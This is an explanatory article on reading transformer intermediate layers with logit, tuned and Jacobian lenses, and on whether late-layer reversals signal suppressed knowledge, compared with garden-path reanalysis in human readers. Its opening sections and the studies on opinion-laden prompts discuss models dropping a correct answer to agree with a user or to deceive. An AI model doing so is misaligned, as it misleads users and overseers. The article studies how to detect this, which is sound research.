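# Late-layer reversals of earlier predictions as a signal of suppressed model knowledge

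## How intermediate layers are read, and what a reversal is

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that compute these probabilities in a series of steps called layers. The prediction develops gradually across the layers, and researchers can estimate at each layer which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Sometimes the leading answer in the middle layers differs from the one the last layers produce. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might rank "Canberra" first halfway through but output "Sydney".

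Such reversals interest people who study honesty in AI systems because they look like signs of suppressed knowledge, meaning an answer that the model can give and use under neutral conditions but does not give here. A model might drop a right answer to agree with a user (sycophancy), because the prompt asks for a false one, or because a false answer serves some goal (deception). But a reversal might also involve no suppression, since intermediate layers hold unfinished work that often favors a wrong answer. Similarly, people reading a garden-path sentence adopt the reading its opening suggests and give it up when a later word rules it out, without hiding anything.

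### From a prompt to a next word

A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For most purposes, readers can think of tokens as words.

The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of the early work ran, the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector at each word position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds a result to it:

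h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and F_l(h_l) is what that layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have written so far, and it does no processing of its own.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the last position in "The capital of Australia is" can pick up what the model has stored at "Australia". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention uses several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result. The MLP processes each position separately. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that places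 a model's stored facts mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, which is one reason to expect factual answers to appear there rather than in the first layers.

A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. So a late layer can change the leading answer by adding support for a rival or by erasing support for the leader.

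In the output step after the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary word. This gives each word a raw score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a word, appends it to the text and runs again. It makes a prediction at every position, but for a question, usually only the last one matters, because that is where the answer should appear.

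### Reading a layer before the end

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed in 2020 that nothing ties the output step to the last layer. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist applied it to the layers in between and found that GPT-2's intermediate vectors mostly turned into sensible guesses. This is the logit lens:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The result, p_l, is a full set of next-word probabilities read at layer l. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the true output depends on h_l plus the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens treats that sum as zero. In a model with 32 layers, a reading after layer 24 is exactly what the model would output if someone deleted layers 25 to 32.

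The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same outputs, which would make the lens's readings gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to what is already there, so it is easiest to keep the same coordinates throughout, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. The top prediction can still change between layers without any concealment. For the text "model with 175", where the next word was "billion", the readings passed through "million" and ended on a comma. In another test, the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

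The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, repairs two faults of the plain version. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and then leaving it out shifts the readings. The coordinates also drift with depth, so that W_U, which training has fitted to the final layer, can misread an earlier one. The tuned lens puts a trained correction for each layer, a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, in front of the output step:

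p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Belrose and colleagues froze the model and fitted the corrections so that each layer's reading came as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The fitting doesn't use correct answers, so it does little to teach the corrections facts that the model lacks. But the corrections do learn what the model usually predicts at the end. If the last layers regularly overturn a certain kind of answer, a tuned lens trained on enough such cases may show the final answer at earlier layers and obscure the reversal. Deng (2026) found this in *Wrong Before Right*, where a tuned lens trained on the test material shrank the reversals and one trained on general text restored them. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) keeps to the logit lens for a related reason, since it examines how close a layer already is to a readable answer rather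 than what later layers will do with it.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output, and proposes another correction, the Jacobian lens. It replaces A_l with a matrix J_l, which needs no training. J_l measures how a small change in the stream at layer l alters the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Because J_l includes later positions, the lens picks up words that the model is disposed to say at some point, not only next. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings switch from these background concepts to the next word in the last few layers, so a reading can change late even when the model's answer does not. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*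 recommends the method mainly as a source of hypotheses and expects many false positives.

All these lenses have measurable errors, some of them large. Even an accurate reading is only "representational rather than causal evidence" (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026). The word can be read from that layer, but the model may not use it for anything.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Three other tools recur in the experiments. The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal state. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers collect the vectors at some layer for many labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and fit weights so that a weighted sum of each vector's entries predicts the label. Unlike a lens, a probe can test for a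 property that has no word of its own. But because it learns from labels, it can pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Activation patching tests what a state causes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the vector at one layer and position is saved. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved vector in the matching place. If the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris", the vector carried enough to produce "Paris" in the new setting. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of patching matters. Moving a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving a state from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original state was necessary, and a state can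 pass either test but fail the other.

Patching can also check a lens. Gupta and colleagues took the state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and put it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The switch came at about the depth that the tuned lens had indicated, which is decent evidence that the lens readings reflect something real in the model, at least for that task.

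Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value and see what changes. A small change does not prove that the component was unimportant, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost.

### The margin

To follow two rival answers through the layers, one needs a single number for each layer. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer:

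m_l = log p_l(correct) − log p_l(wrong)

The margin is positive when the correct answer is ahead at that layer and negative when the wrong one is. With natural logarithms, a margin of +0.7 means the correct answer is about twice as probable as the wrong one. Softmax divides the exponentials of both raw scores by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction, so the margin also equals the difference between the raw scores. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when different measures disagree. Under the logit lens, the margin measures the residual stream along one fixed direction, the correct answer's row of W_U minus the wrong answer's. Apart from the rescaling, each layer adds to the margin or subtracts from it, so one can work out which layers lowered it.

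Many experiments use multiple-choice questions so that each answer is a single letter. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), for instance, records the scores of the option letters at every layer. At a given layer, A can score well above B but below C, so a margin against B alone would not show that C is ahead.

A late-layer reversal is a change in the sign of the margin between the middle layers and the output. "Middle" has no agreed boundary; Deng looks for leanings towards a wrong answer between 25 and 90 per cent of a model's depth. A reversal from a wrong answer to the right one is a late correction, which Deng reports in three model families. A reversal from the right answer to a wrong one is a late override, and only this kind could signal suppressed knowledge of the correct answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found overrides when they put wrongly labelled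 examples in the prompt. Accuracy was higher partway through the model than at the end.

### Four numbers

For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model is asked for the capital of Australia. The correct answer is "Canberra" and the chosen wrong answer is "Sydney".

| Layer | Margin | Canberra against Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 16 | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 24 | +0.8 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 32 (output) | −1.1 | 1 to 3 |

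At layer 8 the two answers are nearly level. Canberra is clearly ahead at layer 16, less so at layer 24, and behind at the output. The readout changed sign somewhere between layers 24 and 32, from right to wrong, so this is a late override. The slide began earlier, though. The margin lost 0.7 between layers 16 and 24 and another 1.9 after that. (The change of sign between layers 8 and 16 comes too early to count as a late-layer reversal, and with a starting value of −0.2 it would mean little anyway.)

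The margins in the table don't show that Canberra became less probable. Suppose that at layer 16 Canberra has a probability of 4.5 per cent and Sydney 1 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other words, and that at the output Canberra has 20 per cent and Sydney 60. These probabilities give the same margins as the table, yet Canberra's has more than quadrupled, while Sydney's has grown by a larger factor. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately for this reason.

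The four margins also don't show that the model knew the answer. Canberra may have led at layer 16 because the word appeared earlier in the prompt, or because the lens misread that layer. Calling this suppressed knowledge would require, among other conditions, that the model answer "Canberra" to a plain version of the question and use the fact. The margins also don't show why the sign changed. The user may have said the answer was Sydney, or the prompt may have asked for a wrong answer. It's also possible that "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does in the training text, and that the late layers gave that association too much weight.

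### One run or two

Many experiments compare prompts, and it is easy to mistake a difference between two runs for a reversal within one. Two more rows of invented numbers make the distinction plain:

| Run | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Run with a late override | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| User says "I think it's Sydney" | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

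The bottom two runs end at the same margin, 3.4 lower than the margin for the plain question, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell them apart. The model can answer correctly when asked plainly, which means the user's opinion caused the wrong answer in the run that included it. But Canberra is not ahead at any of the four layers in that run, so the late layers had no correct prediction to overturn.

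This distinction matters because published evidence often fits that pattern. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", and compared the logit lens readings layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings for the two conditions diverged at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", despite the paper's title. This result is much closer to the bottom row than to the middle one.

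*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) subtracts the average reading under sycophantic prompts from the average under other prompts. In two of its three models, the gap peaks before the output and then shrinks, which the paper interprets as a sign that the right answer formed and was then overridden in late layers. The shape alone doesn't show this, because a gap between two averages can grow and shrink without either average crossing zero. Halawi and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also track accuracy under false examples on its own. If accuracy drops from one layer to a later one, the answers to at least some questions must have changed from right to wrong.

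Deng's measure combines the two kinds of comparison. For pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive element, such as a negation, Deng subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's at each layer and checks whether the difference changes sign. The subtraction removes any standing preference for a common word like "Sydney", which would otherwise push both margins the same way. But a sign change in the difference doesn't show whether either run reversed by itself, so the separate margins still have to be checked.

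## Garden-path sentences and reanalysis in human readers

People also change their answers partway through, and the clearest cases come from reading. Since the 1970s, psychologists have given readers garden-path sentences and measured what happens at the word that rules out the first interpretation. They call the switch to another interpretation reanalysis. The experiments show fairly precisely when readers have difficulty, but researchers still disagree about what readers do next and how much of the first interpretation survives.

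### One sentence, word by word

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) discuss the example "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*. The verb "hunted" can be used with or without an object, so the reader doesn't yet know whether one will follow. When "the deer" arrives, readers normally make it the object, so that the man is hunting the deer. One explanation is late closure, a general habit of attaching new words to the current clause. Another is that "hunt" may usually have an object, and that no comma has closed the clause.

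The verb "ran" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the deer", which the reader has already taken as the object of "hunted". The reader must make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and also drop it as the object of "hunted", so that the man is now hunting something the sentence doesn't name. Someone who does only the first step will believe both that the deer ran and that the man was hunting it. A comma after "hunted" prevents this misreading.

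### The original eye-movement experiment

Most readers don't notice small misreadings of this kind, so asking about them isn't much use. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, instead tracked the eye movements of 16 undergraduates. Half of the 32 test sentences had the same kind of ambiguity as the deer example. One began "Since Jay always jogs a mile" and continued either "this seems like a short distance to him", which fits the first reading, or "seems like a very short distance to him", which doesn't. Each also had a longer version, in which Jay jogged "a mile and a half". The other 16 sentences had a different ambiguity. In "Sally found out the answer was in the book", for example, "the answer" first looks like the object of "found out". Each student read only one version of each sentence, mixed in with 72 unrelated sentences.

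In the long versions, readers spent 68 milliseconds per letter on sentences that overturned the first reading and only 50 on those that confirmed it. In the short versions, the figures were 57 and 55. On the first pass, readers went through the ambiguous phrase ("a mile and a half") at about the same speed in every version, and no more slowly than through the words before it. They slowed down when they reached the words that resolved the ambiguity. In the long sentences that overturned the first reading, the last fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) before those words averaged 236 milliseconds, and the first fixation on them averaged 301. When the continuation confirmed the first reading, the increase was only from 243 to 260.

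Frazier and Rayner also recorded where readers looked back to. About half of all backward eye movements ended in the ambiguous phrase, and about a third of all backward movements went there directly from the words that had caused the trouble. Readers rarely returned to the beginning before reaching the end, as they would have if they repaired a sentence by starting again. They also mostly didn't move backwards bit by bit, as they would have if they retraced their steps. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers usually diagnose what went wrong and revise only that part, a process they called selective reanalysis. It didn't always work, and three readers in particular often pressed on with long fixations and tiny eye movements, apparently lost, and then reread the whole sentence. Some readers seemed to repair the sentence without looking back at all, so eye movements are an imperfect record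 of the repair.

The sentences had no commas, which is a fair objection to half of the material, since many writers would have put one after "jogs". But the "found out" sentences don't take a comma and showed the same jump at the same point.

The longer phrases may have been harder because readers had held the wrong reading for longer. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) tested whether length itself caused the difficulty. The sentence was still easy to reanalyze when adjectives were added before the noun, as in "the brown and furry deer", but hard when words were added after it, as in "the deer that was brown and furry". In the second case, the reader meets "deer" early and can treat it as the thing hunted for several more words.

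### One reading or several

Frazier and Rayner took their results as support for a serial account, in which the reader builds one interpretation, follows it until it fails and then repairs it. The results did not fit two alternatives. If readers built every possible interpretation at once and gave each equal attention, the extra work should have slowed them in the ambiguous phrase, whichever way the sentence ended. If readers delayed the decision until they had enough information, they should have read the deciding words about equally slowly in both versions.

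As Frazier and Rayner admit, these were the simplest versions of the alternatives. A reader might keep several readings but rank them. On such an account, the reader first ranks "the man hunted the deer" well above the reading in which the deer starts a new clause, and "ran" reverses the order. Traxler (2014) describes a family of theories in which rival analyses become more or less prominent in this way, depending on the context and on how people usually use the words. A ranked account also predicts difficulty only when the sentence contradicts the top-ranked reading. The 1982 data therefore don't rule it out, although they do suggest that keeping a second reading takes little effort, if people do it.

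In the serial account, the reader has to build the correct reading from scratch when "ran" arrives, whereas in the ranked account the reader already has it and must move it to the top of the ranking. Timing alone can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because how long each process takes depends on details the theories leave open.

### Surprisal

A third account does without a separate repair process. Its measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

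surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. John Hale proposed in 2001 that surprisal measures the effort of processing a word, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. In the strong form of the theory, reading time increases linearly with surprisal in both garden-path and ordinary sentences.

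An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain the deer sentence. Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", a reader gives 95 per cent probability to the reading in which the deer is the object and 5 per cent to the one in which it starts a new clause. Suppose also that "ran" has no chance of being the next word on the first reading and a 1 per cent chance on the second. Its overall probability is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is a surprisal of about 11 bits. A comma after "hunted" would leave only the second reading, and the surprisal of "ran" would be 6.6 bits. The missing comma therefore adds 4.3 bits, which would be the whole garden-path effect.

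The 4.3 bits measure how much the reader's beliefs about the structure change, as the probability of the right reading rises from 5 per cent to 100. The other 6.6 bits measure how unusual "ran" is once the structure is clear. The theory predicts that each bit adds the same processing difficulty, whichever kind it is.

### Too small by a factor of ten or more

Nobody can observe a reader's probabilities directly, so researchers borrow them from language models. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 2,000 people. The participants pressed a key to reveal each word. The garden-path items came in three types, closely matched in wording, so that "remained" is the word that causes the trouble in each of these:

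- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" (the girl whom someone fed the lamb)
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm"
- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm"

Each garden-path sentence has an unambiguous counterpart, such as "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Huang and colleagues estimated from ordinary filler sentences how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then predicted the slowdown in the garden-path sentences from the surprisal that two kinds of language model assigned to the critical words.

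Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) report in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that the slowdowns predicted from surprisal were roughly a tenth to a thirtieth of the real ones. The predicted order of difficulty was also wrong. People slow down most at sentences of the "fed" type, less at the "attacked" type and least at the "found" type. Surprisal also accounted for only part of the variation between individual sentences of the same type.

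There are two possible explanations. "Remained" might be much less likely for human readers than the models' probabilities imply, in which case the theory could still be right if it used better probabilities. Or the probabilities might be about right, and people might need extra effort to revise their first interpretation of the sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues pursued the first possibility by building a model for which the theory works. They further trained three sizes of GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that reading times calculated from the models' surprisal came closer to human reading times. They had to prevent the models from improving the fit by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words, which would have made each bit count for more milliseconds. They tested the models on held-out sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words didn't occur in the training set. The tuned models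 captured the slowdowns on these sentences and became better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, without losing their general abilities. Models tuned on one type of garden path also did well on the others.

This refutes the claim that no language model could explain garden paths through surprisal. It is much weaker evidence that surprisal does explain them in people. The training adjusted the probabilities to match the slowdowns that the theory is supposed to explain, and nobody has independently measured how unlikely human readers find "remained". Asking people to guess the next word doesn't provide this measurement, because almost nobody guesses a word with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Yoshida and colleagues ask what evidence could still falsify the theory.

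Eye movements offer one kind of evidence. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read similar sentences in full, and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from many different models. When readers moved on from the critical word to the next one, surprisal predicted fairly well how much extra time they had spent on the critical word. It failed to predict how often they went back, or how long they then spent rereading. The pattern was much the same for all 409 sets. A poor match between the models' expectations and people's would probably have made the forward-reading predictions worse too, so this favours the view that detecting or correcting an error takes extra effort. It may also explain Yoshida's success. Key-press times combine stages of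 reading that eye-tracking can separate, so a model trained to match them may have learned probabilities that also reflect the effort of repair.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, keep the change in a reader's beliefs about sentence structure but drop the part of surprisal that depends on how unusual the word is. In the invented example, they would count the 4.3 bits and ignore the 6.6. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" require much the same structural update at the last word, even though "table" is far more surprising.

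To measure the change, Zhou and colleagues trained a parser, a program that assigns probabilities to possible sentence structures. It sees the sentence up to a given word, with the rest masked, much as the people in the key-press experiment saw dashes in place of the words to come. If q is the parser's distribution over structures before a word and p the one after it, the size of the update is

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p(x) · (p(x)/q(x))^(α−1)

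where the sum runs over every structure x. This is the Rényi divergence, and α is a setting that controls how heavily it weights the leading structures. If the new word leaves only one structure standing, as "ran" does in the example, every α gives the same answer, log(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. The choice matters when several structures remain possible.

This measure fits garden-path reading times better than surprisal does, which supports the view that the difficulty comes from revising the sentence's structure and not just from meeting an unlikely word. But it captures only the size of the revision, so it can't show whether readers build a new interpretation or promote a lower-ranked one they already had.

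### Discarded readings linger

All these experiments measure how hard the revision is, but Christianson and colleagues asked whether readers finish it. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences at their own pace and then answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The grammar doesn't allow that reading in any version of the sentences, so the right answer was always no.

| The student read that, while Bill hunted, ... | Wrong "yes" answers |
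|---|---|
| the deer ran into the woods | 28.6% |
| the deer that was brown and graceful ran into the woods | 43.7% |
| the deer paced in the zoo | 11.1% |
| (with "the pheasant" after "hunted") the deer ran into the woods | 10.7% |

The first three versions had no comma. The last version gave Bill something else to hunt, so readers had no reason to treat "the deer" as the object. Wrong answers became more common when "the deer" came early in a long phrase, as expected from Ferreira and Henderson's work, and much less common when the rest of the sentence made the first reading implausible. Students were about as confident in their wrong answers after the plausible garden paths as in their right ones, so they probably weren't guessing.

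In another experiment, students answered about 90 per cent of questions about the main clause correctly ("Did the steak fall to the floor?" after a sentence in which Harry chewed). So they had found a subject for the second verb, but many still read the same noun as the object of the first. The usual comprehension checks in such studies may therefore be unreliable. Frazier and Rayner's readers answered nearly every question correctly, but the questions were about arbitrary details and could easily have missed a misreading.

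Some of the "yes" answers can be explained by ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and a deer runs off, it's reasonable to guess that he was hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues measured how often students make this guess by reversing the clauses, which removes the garden path. Students still gave the wrong answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the original order, so most of the wrong answers in that experiment could have been inferences.

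Verbs like "dress" provide a cleaner test because "Anna dressed", with no object, can only mean that she dressed herself, so readers can't reasonably infer that she dressed the baby. Yet after sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", students said that she had dressed the baby 66 per cent of the time. When the clauses were reversed, they said so 12.5 per cent of the time. In a separate group, adding a comma after "dressed" reduced the figure from 57 per cent to 11.5 per cent. Each group had only 16 students, but the differences are too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

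Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers often stop once the repair is "good enough", meaning that every verb has a subject and the result makes sense. They considered whether readers build the right structure but the old one then competes with it. They doubted this because the newer structure should win and the competition should lower confidence. Some of the same researchers later accepted a version of that idea in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013). They used eye-tracking to distinguish a failure to build the right structure from a failure to discard the wrong one, and attributed the misinterpretations to competition between the two structures.

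A discarded reading can also affect what people write next. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues, 2006), participants read a garden-path sentence or the same sentence with a comma, and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". People tend to reuse sentence structures they have just met, so if the discarded reading were still active, they should more often give the new verb an object, as in "While the nurse washed the baby". *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), which finds a similar trace in language models, reports that in the first of the three experiments participants added an object in 33.6 per cent of completions after a garden path and 29.1 per cent after the comma version. The difference is small, and Ding notes that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the discarded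 reading from that of the comma. However, participants weren't asked about the garden-path sentence, so a question can't have revived the discarded reading. The result fits either incomplete reanalysis or complete reanalysis that left a memory of the first reading.

### A change of reading without concealment

In both the serial and ranked accounts, the reader favours "the man hunted the deer", as the only reading or the leading one, until "ran" arrives. That reading is wrong, and the reader revises it because "ran" rules it out. Before then, the reader has good reason to believe it and no better answer to hide. When part of the wrong reading survived revision, readers stated it openly and confidently when asked.

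In the terms used for model layers, this is a late correction from wrong to right. A reader would be concealing knowledge only if they had worked out that Anna dressed herself, still believed it, and answered that she had dressed the baby. Nothing in these experiments suggests that any reader did that. The students who answered wrongly had most likely never finished correcting their first impression.

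## How far the comparison with garden paths holds inside a model

The comparison with human readers holds up much better for a model's successive words than for its successive layers. A model takes in words one after another, as a reader does, and runs through all its layers at each word. (It can process the words of a prompt in parallel, but the result is the same as if it had read them in order.) A garden path plays out over words, because the reader has to revise an interpretation when a new word arrives. A late-layer reversal happens at a single position, usually the last, when the model already has the whole question.

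### A discarded reading stays in the context

When a transformer reaches "ran" in the deer sentence, it has already computed the residual stream at "the deer", with the deer as the thing hunted, and it can't change those vectors. Later positions can attend to them, but also to the vectors at "ran" and after it, which may reflect the corrected interpretation. The architecture alone doesn't determine which vectors the later text will depend on.

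Ding tested this in open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model read a garden-path sentence and then the start of an unrelated one about a nurse and a baby. Ding compared two places for the comma:

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A high L means that the model leans towards making the baby the object of "washed". If the discarded reading of the first sentence is still at work, it should raise L. But a missing comma or an unusual verb could also raise it, so Ding used four versions of the first sentence:

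| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods |
| Verb can't take an object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods |

Within each column, Ding subtracted the lower row's L from the upper row's, then subtracted the right column's difference from the left column's. This leaves only the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb like "hunted", the one combination that misleads readers.

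Averaged over 22 of the 24 models, this residue was 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. It was 76 per cent as large as the effect of a sentence in which the deer is the object, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". It was positive in all 22 models, but about half as large on a fresh set of sentences. The residue was much weaker when Ding replaced "the deer" with "they". About two thirds of it depended on a noun that could be an object, so a learned habit of leaving out commas is unlikely to explain most of it.

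Ding used activation patching to find where the residue came from. Replacing the states at "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the model had already treated the deer as a subject, left only 37 per cent of the residue across nine models and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left it intact. Replacing the states at "the deer" in only the upper half of the layers also had no effect in two of the three models where Ding tried it. So the discarded reading survives mostly in the lower and middle layers, at a word the model has already passed, and a lens applied to the last position of a prompt doesn't read the states there.

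The words after the disambiguation have their own effect. The more surprising "ran" was, the less strongly the model predicted an object in the next garden path, and patching traced this adaptation mainly to the states of the main clause. Both analyses therefore remain in the context, at different positions. Slattery and colleagues similarly proposed that two structures compete in human readers.

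Ding found similar persistence outside grammar. Each prompt gave a statement and its correction, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", and ended with "To confirm, the meeting is on" for the model to complete. In a control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were between about 2 and 10 times higher when Thursday had first been given as the day of the meeting than in the control. These figures only compare two prompts, so they don't show that the models usually answered "Thursday". In three models, including the 70-billion-parameter one, the old value reached the answer at least partly through a direct route from the original statement. In the other six, it came through the positions after that statement, including the correction itself.

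The resemblance to people is less clear than these results suggest. Human participants added an object slightly more often after a garden path than after its comma version. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models that Ding tested did the opposite. After a sentence without a comma, up to 29 per cent of a model's completions were garden-path sentences without commas, which count as having no object. The participants said their completions aloud, so punctuation didn't matter. Once Ding excluded these completions, all 12 models in the experiment showed the human pattern.

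### Both readings at once

A model's internal state can also hold both readings before the sentence resolves the ambiguity. *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) gave an early sign of this by comparing GPT-2's states for ambiguous sentences with its states for clarified versions. In some sentences, the states diverged just before a word that could have triggered a garden path but didn't. Surprisal didn't show this divergence because it depends on the word that actually comes next.

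Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked inside a model for the competing readings of a sentence. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's state into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed. If "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, Hanna and Mueller found features for objects, subjects and the ends of clauses that affected this choice. When they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and marked the clause as ending at "signed", the model switched its preference from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features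 had no effect.

On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active in the ambiguous sentences. Probes trained on sentences with known structure also gave both readings some probability at every layer except the last, where the probes worked poorly. This looks more like the ranked account of human reading than the serial one, because the model doesn't need to build the second reading from nothing. But the model may have only pieces of each reading and nothing that represents them as competing.

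Hanna and Mueller then asked whether the model repairs its first reading or builds a new one. They gave Gemma-2-2b complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone had fed the boy the chicken, and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model's answer should depend on the grammatical features it computed earlier if it repaired its reading, and on new ones if it reanalysed the sentence. The model answered 71 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly, but neither pattern appeared. The features behind its answers hardly overlapped with the earlier ones, and many had nothing to do with grammar. Some promoted "Yes" and were also active on phrases like "Of course".

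This negative result is weak evidence. The features that Hanna and Mueller identified reproduced only 7 to 23 per cent of Gemma's preference between continuations, so a repair mechanism could easily be missing from them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) also argue that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such sentences, because their training treats the concepts at each word as independent of those at earlier words.

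Ding's finding that later text does use the old grammatical analysis doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because Ding measured how models continue a text, while Hanna and Mueller measured how a model answers a question, and the two can differ. Ding's models also tended to say that the man hunted the deer, but the sentences that produced the most wrong answers weren't the ones that left the largest residue.

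### Springfield or Chicago

Experiments on layers instead test whether an answer changes while the model processes a single position. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this with questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. They used 18 text models, three sizes from each of six families, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

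One task was to complete "The capital of Illinois is". The correct answer is Springfield, but Chicago is much larger and comes to mind more easily. In 42 items like this one, the wrong answer was the biggest city. Another 20 items, such as Paris against Marseille, had no tempting wrong answer. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens at every layer to compute the margin between the first tokens of the two answers.

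They summarised the margins in two numbers. If m_l is the margin at layer l, L the last layer and m_min the lowest margin at any layer, the "change of mind" is

CoM = 0, if m_min ≥ 0

CoM = min(0, m_L) − m_min, if m_min < 0

It measures how far the model recovers from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, and any lead for the right answer at the end adds nothing. The "time to decision" is the first layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the end:

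TTD = min{l : m_k ≥ 0 for every layer k from l to L}

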